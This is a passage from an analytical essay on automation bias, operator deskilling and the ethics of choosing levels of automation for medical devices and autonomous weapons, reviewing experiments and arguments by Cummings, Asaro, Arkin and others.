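The daily average also doesn't reflect busy periods. If 150 of the recommendations arrive within two hours while both reviewers are on duty, each reviewer has 96 seconds per recommendation.

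Reviewers would probably start with the recommendations that the software marks as uncertain. This works if the software marks doubtful cases reliably, but nobody then checks for errors in the recommendations it leaves unmarked. The organisation can close the 34-hour shortfall by adding reviewers or having the software make fewer recommendations, but not by telling the two reviewers to be more careful.

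Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that an error isn't automation bias if an unreasonable workload gave the operator no real chance to check the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output without seeking or heeding evidence against it. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli system that listed potential targets in Gaza, where analysts reportedly spent only seconds on some names. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the reports of such short reviews were probably wrong, and attribute the outcome to the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. The distinction is useful whichever account is right, because training reviewers to resist bias doesn't give them more time to check.

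Time pressure may also make automation bias worse. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) cites her own earlier research for the view that the bias is a particular problem when operators have many possible solutions and little time. An operator retargeting a missile in flight, for example, may have only minutes to redirect it, and software can compare the options much faster than a person can. The article gives no error rates for such tasks, so it supports the concern but doesn't show how large the effect is.

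### Information that doesn't depend on the machine

An operator can't test a machine's recommendation against evidence that contains the same error, and taking more readings from the same faulty sensor doesn't help. Suppose a laboratory swaps two patients' blood samples, and software uses the wrong result to recommend a dose of heparin. The dose will look right to a nurse who checks it against that result. The nurse could catch the error with evidence from another source, such as signs that the patient is bleeding.

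Sometimes the information is available but operators can't use it in time. In 1988 the controllers of the American warship USS Vincennes believed an Iranian airliner was descending towards them, but it was climbing, and the ship shot it down. According to Cummings, the display didn't show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing, so controllers had to calculate this during combat by comparing readings from different times.

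Language models create a further difficulty because they can supply the evidence for their own answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answers and citations, judged whether the citations supported the answers, and could change their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

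In 48 cases, the physician began with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one. These cases test whether physicians can catch the system's errors. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them, or 65%. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the citations supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. The system had selected the citations, so they weren't an independent check on its answer. These numbers are small, though, and the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, so the errors that came with convincing citations may also have been the hardest to recognise.

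Operators also need a way to notice what the machine misses. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* that eye tracking showed they looked at these cases less. The full image was on the screen either way, but readers seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that there was nothing to find. The size of the drop is uncertain because the experiment had only ten readers and used cases chosen to include many errors.

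### Following the machine against the evidence

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested whether people would use evidence that contradicted a machine's advice when both were on the same screen. Eighty students did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

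In the project's final report to NASA, in *Automation*, Skitka reports that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. These are errors of omission, in which the operator does nothing because the machine gave no alert. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

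Cummings's summary makes the second result sound worse than it was. Cummings writes that 39 of 40 participants made errors of commission and "almost always" followed wrong instructions. In the original figures, nearly everyone followed at least one wrong instruction, but only 23% followed all six.

The aid still raised the total score, from 83.7 correct responses out of 100 to 88.7. Students who had it gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled correctly and lost about six on the 12 it got wrong. So the aid would do more harm than good if a mistake on one of those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on one of the other 88.

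Professional pilots have made similar errors in simulators. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which 75% of pilots followed an automated checklist's instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire, while 25% made the same error with a traditional checklist. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Asking operators afterwards is therefore a poor way to find out what they checked.

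Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, where the operator never looks at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, where the operator sees it and follows the machine anyway. The student experiment couldn't separate the two because it didn't show whether a student who pressed the wrong button had looked at the gauge. The difference matters for design because a more prominent gauge could help someone who hadn't looked at it, but probably not someone who saw it and trusted the aid more.

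Motivation seems to have played a part as well. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map, or that it made them more accurate, made more errors of both kinds (correlations of .44 to .66). In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka found no significant difference between individuals and two-person crews, and an instruction to verify everything had no significant effect either. A hospital that has two people review the same recommendation shouldn't assume this doubles the chance of catching an error.

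The aid gave correct instructions about 94% of the time, so a student busy with a joystick had some reason to rely on it, and it would be unfair to blame all of this on laziness. Alberdi (2009) argues that calling such behaviour "over-reliance" can lead to ineffective remedies, because training and new procedures don't address all its causes.

### Whether skill protects people from wrong advice

People who do a task badly on their own can't easily tell when to overrule the machine, as with the fake hotel reviews. This complicates the results of the largest experiment on military decisions, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran with 9,000 adults in nine countries and reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst,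 and could change their answer.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate it. But they counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants had also identified an average of only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so changing their answer may have been sensible for many of them.

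Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it, cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

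The researchers suggest that the academy's training in AI and military decisions may explain the difference. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft in practice, getting 77% correct against 52%. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of other ways cadets differ.

Both groups also failed to switch to correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who keeps that answer isn't rejecting the advice. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, 236 cadets would have had about 524 easy trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with them, and the paper counts 516.

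Wrong advice also affects doctors, who know their material far better than the public knows aircraft. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. A purported AI system suggested a grade for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
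| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, although the most experienced group had only five people. Another weakness is that nobody graded the mammograms without a suggestion. The 12 with wrong suggestions may simply have been harder to grade, in which case the table overstates the effect of the advice.

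*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoided this problem by having nine readers assess the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable on their own but only 23% with the AI. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Experience isn't a dependable safeguard, though. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in the 1998 study of pilots, experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

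Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

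Physicians given the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so the drop on the faulty ones was probably larger. The trial doesn't show that bad advice was worse than none, because no group worked without the model, or how much the course helped, because everyone had taken it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a similar trial in 2026, found that cues about the reliability of each answer raised scores by 7.6 percentage points.

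People can defer to other people much as they defer to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A colleague who has accepted the machine's answer may therefore pass on its error. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view.

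### What the choice of participants limits

| Experiment | Participants | How often the advice was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skitka and colleagues | 80 students | 12 of 100 events, half of them missed alerts |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 members of the public | About half of the recommendations |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | About half of the recommendations |
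| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 50 suggestions |
| 2025 trial with ChatGPT-4o | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases, for half of the physicians |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | About 1 question in 8 |

The medical results come from professionals doing something close to their normal work, but the results on identifying aircraft come from members of the public and officer cadets. Serving officers might do better, because they have more practice, or worse, because they may have used a system for months without seeing it fail. Kahn and colleagues call for tests with sergeants and with officers later in their careers.

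The advice in all these experiments was also wrong far more often than a hospital or army would accept from a system in use, which probably made wrong advice easier to catch than in real work. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of this kind when an aid is consistently very accurate. But nobody in these experiments could harm a patient or shoot down an aircraft, and people may check more carefully when those risks are real.

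A designer can't adopt a published figure for how often people catch a machine's errors, because the figures depend on the task and on how the researchers counted, as well as on the people. Students resisted about 35% of the wrong instructions, inexperienced radiologists graded 20% of mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion, and dermatology physicians who began with the right answer kept it 65% of the time.

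### Losing the skill needed to step in

An operator who can catch a system's errors when it is new may be less able to do so later. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to take over when something goes wrong. But people keep their skills by doing routine work, so automating it removes the practice they need to take over. The cases left to the operator are also unusual and often urgent, and they require more skill than the routine ones did.

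Bainbridge also saw that the problem can stay hidden for years. The first people to supervise an automated system usually learned the job by hand and still draw on that experience, but their successors may never have done the job without the machine. If a hospital finds that its nurses catch most of the errors made by new dosing software, it has tested nurses who learned to work out doses themselves. The result may not hold for nurses hired ten years later.

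The best-known medical evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks possible adenomas on the video, but their doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the examinations.

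Doctors working without the software found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for other factors.

The main objection is that the study did not randomly assign patients or doctors. The two groups of examinations came from different months, and the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. If doctors tended to use the software for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the unaided detection rate would fall even if no doctor had lost skill. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss would last. The doctors may have lost the ability to spot adenomas, or they may just have got used to waiting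 for a prompt, which a few weeks without the software might reverse.

The study doesn't show that the software harmed patients overall. In a randomised trial with 685 patients that Sánchez also reviews, similar software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Doctors could find more adenomas with the software yet become worse at finding them without it, which would matter whenever it broke down or missed something. A hospital could test this more clearly by choosing AI-free days at random and, on those days, comparing doctors who normally use the software with doctors who haven't started using it.

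## Deciding whether the best-performing level is morally acceptable

It may be wrong to build a system at the level of automation with the least expected harm, even if the designer has measured how often operators catch the machine's errors in real working conditions. Cummings wrote in 2006 that for interfaces that affect human life, such as those of weapons and medical devices, the level that seems most effective to a designer "may not be the most ethical". Most people would agree with this claim, partly because it can mean several different things.

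### What Cummings's claim could mean

On one reading, the designer measured the wrong thing. Suppose a missile battery takes nine seconds to engage under control by consent and four under control by veto, so the designer chooses veto. If veto also leads to more attacks on friendly aircraft, the designer should have measured deaths rather than speed. Cummings gives this reading some support, arguing that efficiency shouldn't necessarily come first and that an efficient system can still be ineffective if the right decision depends on knowledge its algorithm lacks.

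On another reading, the designer ignored how the level of automation affects the operator's sense of responsibility, which is the subject of much of Cummings's article. People who use a highly automated system may come to feel that the machine is in charge and that they are not responsible for the results. A test lasting one afternoon would probably miss this, because an operator who checks everything in the first week may be approving everything without checking by the sixth month.

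Better measurement can deal with both problems. For the first, the designer weights errors by the harm they cause, as in the example with 10,000 decisions. For the second, the designer repeats the test after operators have used the system for months. Cummings describes an experiment from 2000 in which people had to justify their strategies and results in simulated flights. This accountability reduced errors of omission and commission and improved overall performance. So if a level of automation weakens operators' sense of responsibility, the effect should appear in their error rates when the test is long enough.

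Some people would say that a soldier who kills ought to feel responsible for it, even if the feeling changes nothing about who dies. Error rates can't measure that responsibility. This view fits a third reading of the claim, that a person must make certain decisions whatever the outcomes. Cummings doesn't state this reading outright, but it is the only one on which the conflict is permanent. If a person must make the decision to kill, then a weapon that fires unless someone vetoes it is wrong, even if tests show that it kills fewer innocent people than the same weapon when it fires only with someone's consent.

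The selection procedure that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 has no step for deciding whether a level of automation is morally acceptable. They list liability among the further criteria a designer may consider, but no moral criteria. Liability concerns who pays or faces penalties after something goes wrong. A manufacturer could accept full liability for a weapon at level 10 and insure itself against the claims, but that wouldn't settle whether a person should have decided to fire.

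### The argument that a person must decide to kill

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well from the moral question of whether it should make them at all. He argues that even a process "measurably better than human performance" needs human review before it can legitimately start using lethal force. His argument runs roughly as follows:

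1. Killing a person is legitimate only if it isn't arbitrary.
2. A killing is arbitrary unless a responsible person has considered whether there is good enough reason for that particular use of force.
3. A machine isn't a responsible agent, so nothing it computes counts as considering the reasons in this sense.
4. Therefore nobody may let a machine start using lethal force without a person's decision, however few errors it makes.

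Asaro supports the second and third premises by comparing killing in war with courts and with military command. People on trial can argue that the court has misapplied a rule or that the rule shouldn't apply to their case, and he thinks only another person can properly hear such an appeal. A commander can delegate authority to a subordinate, while keeping a duty to supervise, because the subordinate is also answerable, and a machine can't take on that responsibility.

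Asaro also argues that machines can't make the necessary judgements. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, civilians lose their protection from attack when they take part in hostilities. To count as taking part, an act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, and must be meant to help one side in the conflict against the other. A man with a rifle may be fighting for one side or defending his family from looters. Asaro wrote that no known algorithm could weigh conflicting interpretations in the way such judgements require. This claim is weaker now that a language model can set out both interpretations in seconds, though it may not be able to tell from a drone's video which one is true. The four-step argument doesn't rely on the claim, because it applies however well the machine performs.

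The second premise is the most open to challenge. A decision based on a carefully tested rule isn't arbitrary in the usual sense, because people had reasons for the rule and checked how it worked. Asaro could reply that nobody who wrote the rule was considering the particular person being targeted, but much lawful killing in war doesn't meet that standard either. An artillery crew that fires at a map reference may not know how many people are there, let alone who they are.

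Asaro asks for a considered human decision "in each and every use of force", which could mean one decision about a whole attack. That reading would allow the artillery, but might also allow some autonomous weapons. Suppose a commander confirms that a valley contains only enemy tanks and sends in a weapon that attacks tanks there for ten minutes. She has considered who is likely to die and why. If the weapon stays for a week, her decision no longer covers the people who are there on the sixth day. The premise is more defensible if it requires the person deciding to know enough about the likely victims and circumstances for the decision to be about them.

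Other writers emphasise what is lost when no person is involved. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, because doing so requires understanding a person's intentions. Christian Enemark's evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, points out that soldiers sometimes spare an enemy they could lawfully kill. These arguments are partly predictions about who would die, which better evidence could confirm or refute. *Crimes of dispassion*, an article on the morality of systematic killing, makes the harder-to-test claim that autonomous weapons dehumanise those who kill as well as their targets, because they make killing more routine and erode moral restraint.

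Critics of a ban have replied that people simply accept or reject a principle like this. Asaro answers that it is already implicit in the law of war, which requires soldiers to interpret rules and show judgement and compassion. But the states that wrote the Geneva Conventions in 1949 may have assumed human soldiers because there were no others, so their wording doesn't show that they would have rejected a more accurate machine. The principle therefore also needs a moral defence. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) concludes that the case for autonomous targeting in certain restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted, but he still defends the intuition that something would be ethically wrong with it.

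### The argument that someone must answer to the patient

Asaro names denial of healthcare among the decisions to which similar arguments might apply. For medicine in general, the argument would be:

1. Patients have a right to ask for the reasons behind serious decisions about their care, and to challenge them.
2. This right is worth little unless the person who replies can defend the decision, change it if it is wrong, and face consequences for it.
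3. Software can produce an explanation, but it can't face consequences.
4. Therefore a person must either take each serious decision or adopt it as their own.

The option of adopting a decision makes this conclusion much less demanding than the one about killing. A doctor who prescribes an insulin pump, sets its limits and regularly reviews its records can answer for what it does without approving any of its 288 background decisions a day. The argument therefore allows a high level of automation, as long as someone knows enough about the system to answer for it.

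Deciding whether the best-performing level of automation is morally acceptable may be difficult when the system is opaque. Bjerring and Busch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, argue that if AI becomes more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than doctors, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to align their verdicts with it. But they add that doctors often won't be able to meaningfully understand how the AI reached its verdict. A doctor could then have a duty to follow advice that they can't explain.

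How serious this is depends on what the patient asks. If the patient asks whether the software is any good, the doctor can cite a trial in which it missed fewer cancers than specialists did, but that trial doesn't show whether the software took account of the patient's bad reaction to a similar drug ten years ago. To answer that question, the doctor has to be able to find out what information the software used, or check the reaction separately, before adopting its recommendation.

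### The argument from lives saved

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin starts with how soldiers actually behave, citing a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants by needlessly damaging their property or hitting or kicking them. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

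Arkin thinks machines could eventually do better. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. It isn't angry or afraid, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. It also needn't share the human tendency to interpret new information to fit existing expectations, which he suggests was partly why the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner.

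Arkin argues in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that if a weapon follows the law of war better than soldiers do, using it would save civilian lives, and there might even be a moral imperative to use it. He notes that Human Rights Watch had earlier asserted a similar imperative to use precision-guided bombs in cities. He therefore considered it inconsistent for the organisation to demand a ban on autonomous weapons before research had shown whether they could protect civilians better.

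The survey is limited evidence for this. It shows serious misconduct, such as hitting a prisoner or wrecking a house, but a level of automation would only change decisions like approving a target on a screen. Arkin also acknowledges that it is too early to tell whether his project will succeed. In the later paper, he describes a prototype tested only in simulation, expects success "not soon and not easily", and supports a moratorium until such weapons meet international standards. He thinks the weapons should work alongside soldiers in narrow situations, with a person always responsible for their use.

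Asaro replies that most of these benefits don't require a machine to decide. Remote control already keeps soldiers out of danger, which relieves much of the fear and pressure behind their mistakes. If software can distinguish civilians from combatants better than people can, it can advise the person who decides. This is a good answer when people and software are about equally accurate. But in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, when the AI was better than people, the two together did worse than the AI alone. If weapons software follows the same pattern, using it only as an adviser would lead to more deaths than letting it decide. Asaro can still defend his principle, which applies even to machines that outperform people, but he would have to accept those additional deaths.

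Letting the software block attacks would reduce the number of wrong ones. Asaro describes Arkin's proposal for an "ethical governor", a program that stops a weapon from doing anything the program classes as unlawful. A designer could combine this with control by consent, so that an attack needs both the operator's approval and the program's. Suppose an operator approves 1,000 attacks, of which 50 are wrong, and the program blocks 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the others. Wrong attacks would fall from 50 to 10, but the program would also stop about 48 lawful attacks. The machine would never kill without a person's decision, so even someone who accepts Asaro's principle could use it. However, it wouldn't prevent deaths caused by an operator taking too long to approve a shot at an incoming missile.

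Enemark challenges the claim about lives saved by arguing that, even if each attack did less unjust harm, automation might make political violence more likely or help it escalate faster than people could follow. For example, if unjust deaths per attack fell by 30% but the number of attacks rose by 50%, total unjust deaths would rise by 5%, and no test of a single weapon would reveal the increase. But, as Enemark says, predictions about future wars are hard to support in either direction.

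Enemark also questions the standard of comparison. Kiernan, in *Human Factors Considerations in Autonomous Lethal Unmanned Aerial Systems*, reports that supporters of autonomous weapons want machines only to be more reliable than people in the same situation, while Parasuraman and Wickens advised in 2008 against automating decisions about lethal force or human safety until reliability is assured. Enemark points out that under the supporters' standard, worse behaviour by soldiers would make worse machines acceptable. A fairer test would compare the machine with soldiers who have good training, enough time and good displays, since an army could spend its money on those instead of the machine.

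Insisting on a human decision is still difficult to justify if a machine would kill fewer civilians, because some civilians would then die as a result of the requirement, with no say in whether the principle was worth their deaths.

### Whether accuracy should decide in medicine

In medicine, the argument from lives saved is that patients do best when hospitals use the most accurate method available, even if nobody can explain it. Medicine already accepts much that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they have long used lithium to stabilise mood without being sure why it works. Specialists also sometimes rely on intuition that nobody else can inspect. If a hospital rejects accurate software because it is opaque and uses a simpler program that misses more disease, some patients will be harmed.

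Accurate predictions don't always lead to good treatment. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and it rated those with asthma as lower risk than others. The prediction reflected the data, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment improved their chances. A hospital that used the network to decide who could go home might have sent away some of the patients who most needed treatment. Supporters of accuracy rightly reply that a hospital should use software only for the task on which researchers have tested it, but the test then has to measure whether patients get better, which also depends on how doctors and patients use the software's output. A less accurate program could lead to better results if doctors understood it well enough to notice when its prediction didn't fit a patient.

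This dispute is mostly about what to measure, so good trials could settle much of it. Whether someone must answer to the patient is a separate question. A doctor can answer for prescribing lithium by describing the evidence for it, its risks and the alternatives, without knowing how it works. A hospital could therefore accept the argument for accuracy and still require a doctor to adopt the software's decision and answer for it.

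### How a patient differs from a target

A patient normally benefits from a treatment decision and can agree to how it is made. Someone choosing an insulin pump can learn what it does automatically, compare it with injections, and stop using it if they don't like it. They have then chosen how doses are decided, though not each dose. The target of a weapon doesn't benefit from the attack, and nobody asks for their consent. Soldiers who volunteer accept some risk of death, but conscripts and civilians don't, and none of them agrees to the level of automation the enemy uses.

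This supports different levels for selecting an action in medicine and in weapons. If a patient gives informed consent and expects to benefit, and a clinician can be held accountable for the system, the level that does the least harm is usually acceptable, even if it is level 7 or 8. For weapons aimed at people, the argument against arbitrary killing rules out anything above level 5, though it may allow a commander to give a single approval for a short attack on known targets. The designer can then choose the best-performing level that remains.

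The contrast between medicine and weapons is less clear in emergencies. A person in cardiac arrest can't consent. Some public defibrillators analyse the heart rhythm and tell a bystander to press a button, while others give the shock automatically. The automatic kind is acceptable without consent because the patient is likely to die without the shock and would almost certainly have agreed to it.

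An incoming missile has nobody on board, so destroying it doesn't kill anyone directly, and it protects the people the missile would have hit. Asaro lists anti-ballistic missile defences among the borderline cases that a treaty might cover or exempt. The exemption is easy to justify only if the target really is a missile. Control by veto may be acceptable for a ship under missile attack in an empty ocean. Near a busy air route, however, a classification error could kill airline passengers without anyone having decided to attack them.

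A weapon that targets only equipment can still endanger people. Enemark discusses the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that flies over a set area until it detects an enemy radar, then crashes into it. Its designers limited where and how long it can fly, but it apparently has no dependable way to call off an attack if people unexpectedly come close to the radar.

Some medical decisions are closer to targeting than to treatment. Suppose two patients need the last intensive care bed and software ranks them by their chance of survival. The patient who loses the bed doesn't benefit from the ranking and probably didn't agree to it. The same can be true of software that estimates when further treatment is futile, which Cummings discusses. A hospital has a strong reason to stay at level 5 or below for such decisions, even if it allows much more automation in treatment. The acceptable level depends on whether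 the people who may suffer from an error also stand to gain from the system and have agreed to it, or clearly would have.

### Treating the moral requirement as a limit or a weight

A designer can treat the requirement for a human decision either as a strict limit or as one factor to weigh against performance. Under a strict limit, the designer rules out any level at which the machine acts without human approval, however well it performs. To weigh the requirement instead, the designer counts each unapproved decision as a small harm, adds these harms to the harm from errors, and chooses the level with the lowest total.

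In the example with 10,000 decisions, consent produced 178 errors and veto produced 170. If all errors are equally harmful, a designer who treats the requirement as a limit chooses consent and accepts about eight extra errors. A designer who treats it as a weight has to decide how many errors, w, an unapproved decision counts as. Under veto, the operator stops about 50 decisions and the other 9,950 go ahead without approval, so the total for veto is 170 + 9,950w. Consent is better if w is above 8/9,950, or about 0.0008.

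Suppose the designer sets w at 0.001, so that 1,000 unapproved decisions are as bad as one error. The table compares the two methods for the original machine and for the improved one, which makes 20 errors in 10,000 decisions.

| Machine's own errors | Total under consent | Total under veto | Veto total with the weight added | Choice with a limit | Choice with the weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
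| 200 | 178 | 170 | 180 | Consent | Consent |
| 20 | 108 | 26 | 36 | Consent | Veto |

Both methods lead to consent with the original machine. With the better machine, the limit causes 82 extra errors instead of eight, and the weight is no longer large enough to justify them. So a limit that causes few extra errors today may cause many more as machines improve, while a weight will eventually become too small to justify consent unless someone increases it.

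These totals treat all errors as equally harmful. For a weapon aimed at people, carrying out a wrong decision may kill a civilian, while blocking a correct one may let an enemy fighter escape. If the first error is so much worse that consent does less total harm than veto, meeting the moral requirement does not increase harm. In missile defence, blocking a correct decision may let a missile hit a town, so the moral requirement conflicts much more with reducing harm.

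A weight has the advantage of responding to large differences in harm. Few people would insist on an operator's approval if requiring it were certain to cause a thousand deaths. But nobody knows how to measure w, and an army that wants a faster weapon can choose a value low enough to justify it. A limit is easier to write into a contract or treaty, and an inspector can check compliance without agreeing on a value for w.

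A limit can also become a formality. Asaro gives the example of a poorly trained operator who must approve a stream of targets by pressing a button, and who may be no better than an automaton. An army using such a system would accept the drawbacks of control by consent without getting the considered decision that was supposed to justify them.

For decisions to kill people, a limit is the better choice in most cases. The people who would suffer if w were too low have no part in setting it, and the army that sets it benefits from a low value. The case for an exception is strongest where delay would probably kill many people and there is very unlikely to be anyone in or near the target, as when a ship far from other traffic defends itself against incoming missiles. For treatment that a patient has agreed to, a weight makes more sense, because the patient can help to set it. Patients may differ,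 for example, on whether approving every dose from their pump is worth slightly worse glucose control.

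## Keeping someone accountable for the decision

Requiring an operator's approval does not ensure that anyone is accountable for the result. "Accountable" also has several meanings, and changing the level of automation can affect accountability in one sense but not the others.

People feel responsible when they regard an outcome as their own doing. They are answerable if their position obliges them to explain a decision and correct it where possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* calls a similar idea role-responsibility. They are blameworthy if they did something wrong and could have known and acted better. They are liable if the law can punish them or make them pay.

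Suppose a hospital switches its heparin pumps from consent to veto, so that each new dose starts unless a nurse stops it within 30 seconds. One pump gives an overdose while the nurse is helping another patient. The nurse may feel less responsible than if they had pressed a button to approve the dose. They are still answerable because they are in charge of the patient's care, but hardly blameworthy because they had no chance to check the dose. Liability depends on local law and on whether the manufacturer agreed to pay for such errors. The hospital could make a pharmacist answerable for all automatic doses, but this would not change what the nurse could have known or done.

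### The moral buffer

An interface can put psychological distance between people and the harm their decisions cause, which can make them feel less responsible. Cummings calls this distance a "moral buffer". It can form because the harm is far away, or because people treat the machine as an authority or as an agent that makes its own decisions.

Her hospital example is APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), which scores how ill an intensive care patient is and estimates the chance of death. Doctors can consult the score when deciding whether to withdraw life support. APACHE's designers recommended it only for consultation, so formally it is no higher than level 4. But Cummings thinks overworked staff who have seen it predict accurately many times may come to follow it by default. A doctor could then say that the computer made the decision, and the hospital would in effect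 have a closed-loop system without anyone having chosen it.

APACHE is also better at predicting outcomes for groups than for individuals. Suppose 100 patients each have an estimated 90% chance of dying. If the estimate is accurate, about ten would survive with treatment, but the score doesn't identify them. If doctors withdraw life support from all 100, almost all will die, and the hospital's records will make the score look more accurate than it was. A doctor still has to decide whether the estimate fits each patient and what that patient would have wanted.

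Cummings's APACHE example shows how a moral buffer could form, but she doesn't describe any doctor who used the system in this way. She also criticizes a missile-planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She suspects that the dog made planning an attack feel less serious, but reports no test of whether it did.

### How good the evidence on distance is

Cummings relies partly on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s as evidence for the effect of distance. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person, the "learner", increasingly strong electric shocks, which were in fact fake. She reports that 70% of volunteers refused to go on when they could see the learner, compared with 35% when the learner was remote.

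The 70% comes from a different condition, in which volunteers had to press the learner's hand onto a metal plate. When the learner was merely in the same room, 60% refused. Each condition had 40 volunteers, so 14 refused when the learner was in another room, 24 when he was in the same room and 28 when they had to touch him. Seeing the victim still has a large effect, but it is 25 percentage points instead of 35.

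In 2020 Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed the accounts of Milgram's volunteers and found that those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to refuse. Some of the obedience may therefore have come from people who suspected that nobody was being hurt. Milgram also found that obedience fell to roughly a fifth when the experimenter gave orders by telephone rather than in person, so advice on a screen may not influence an operator as much as a person standing beside them would.

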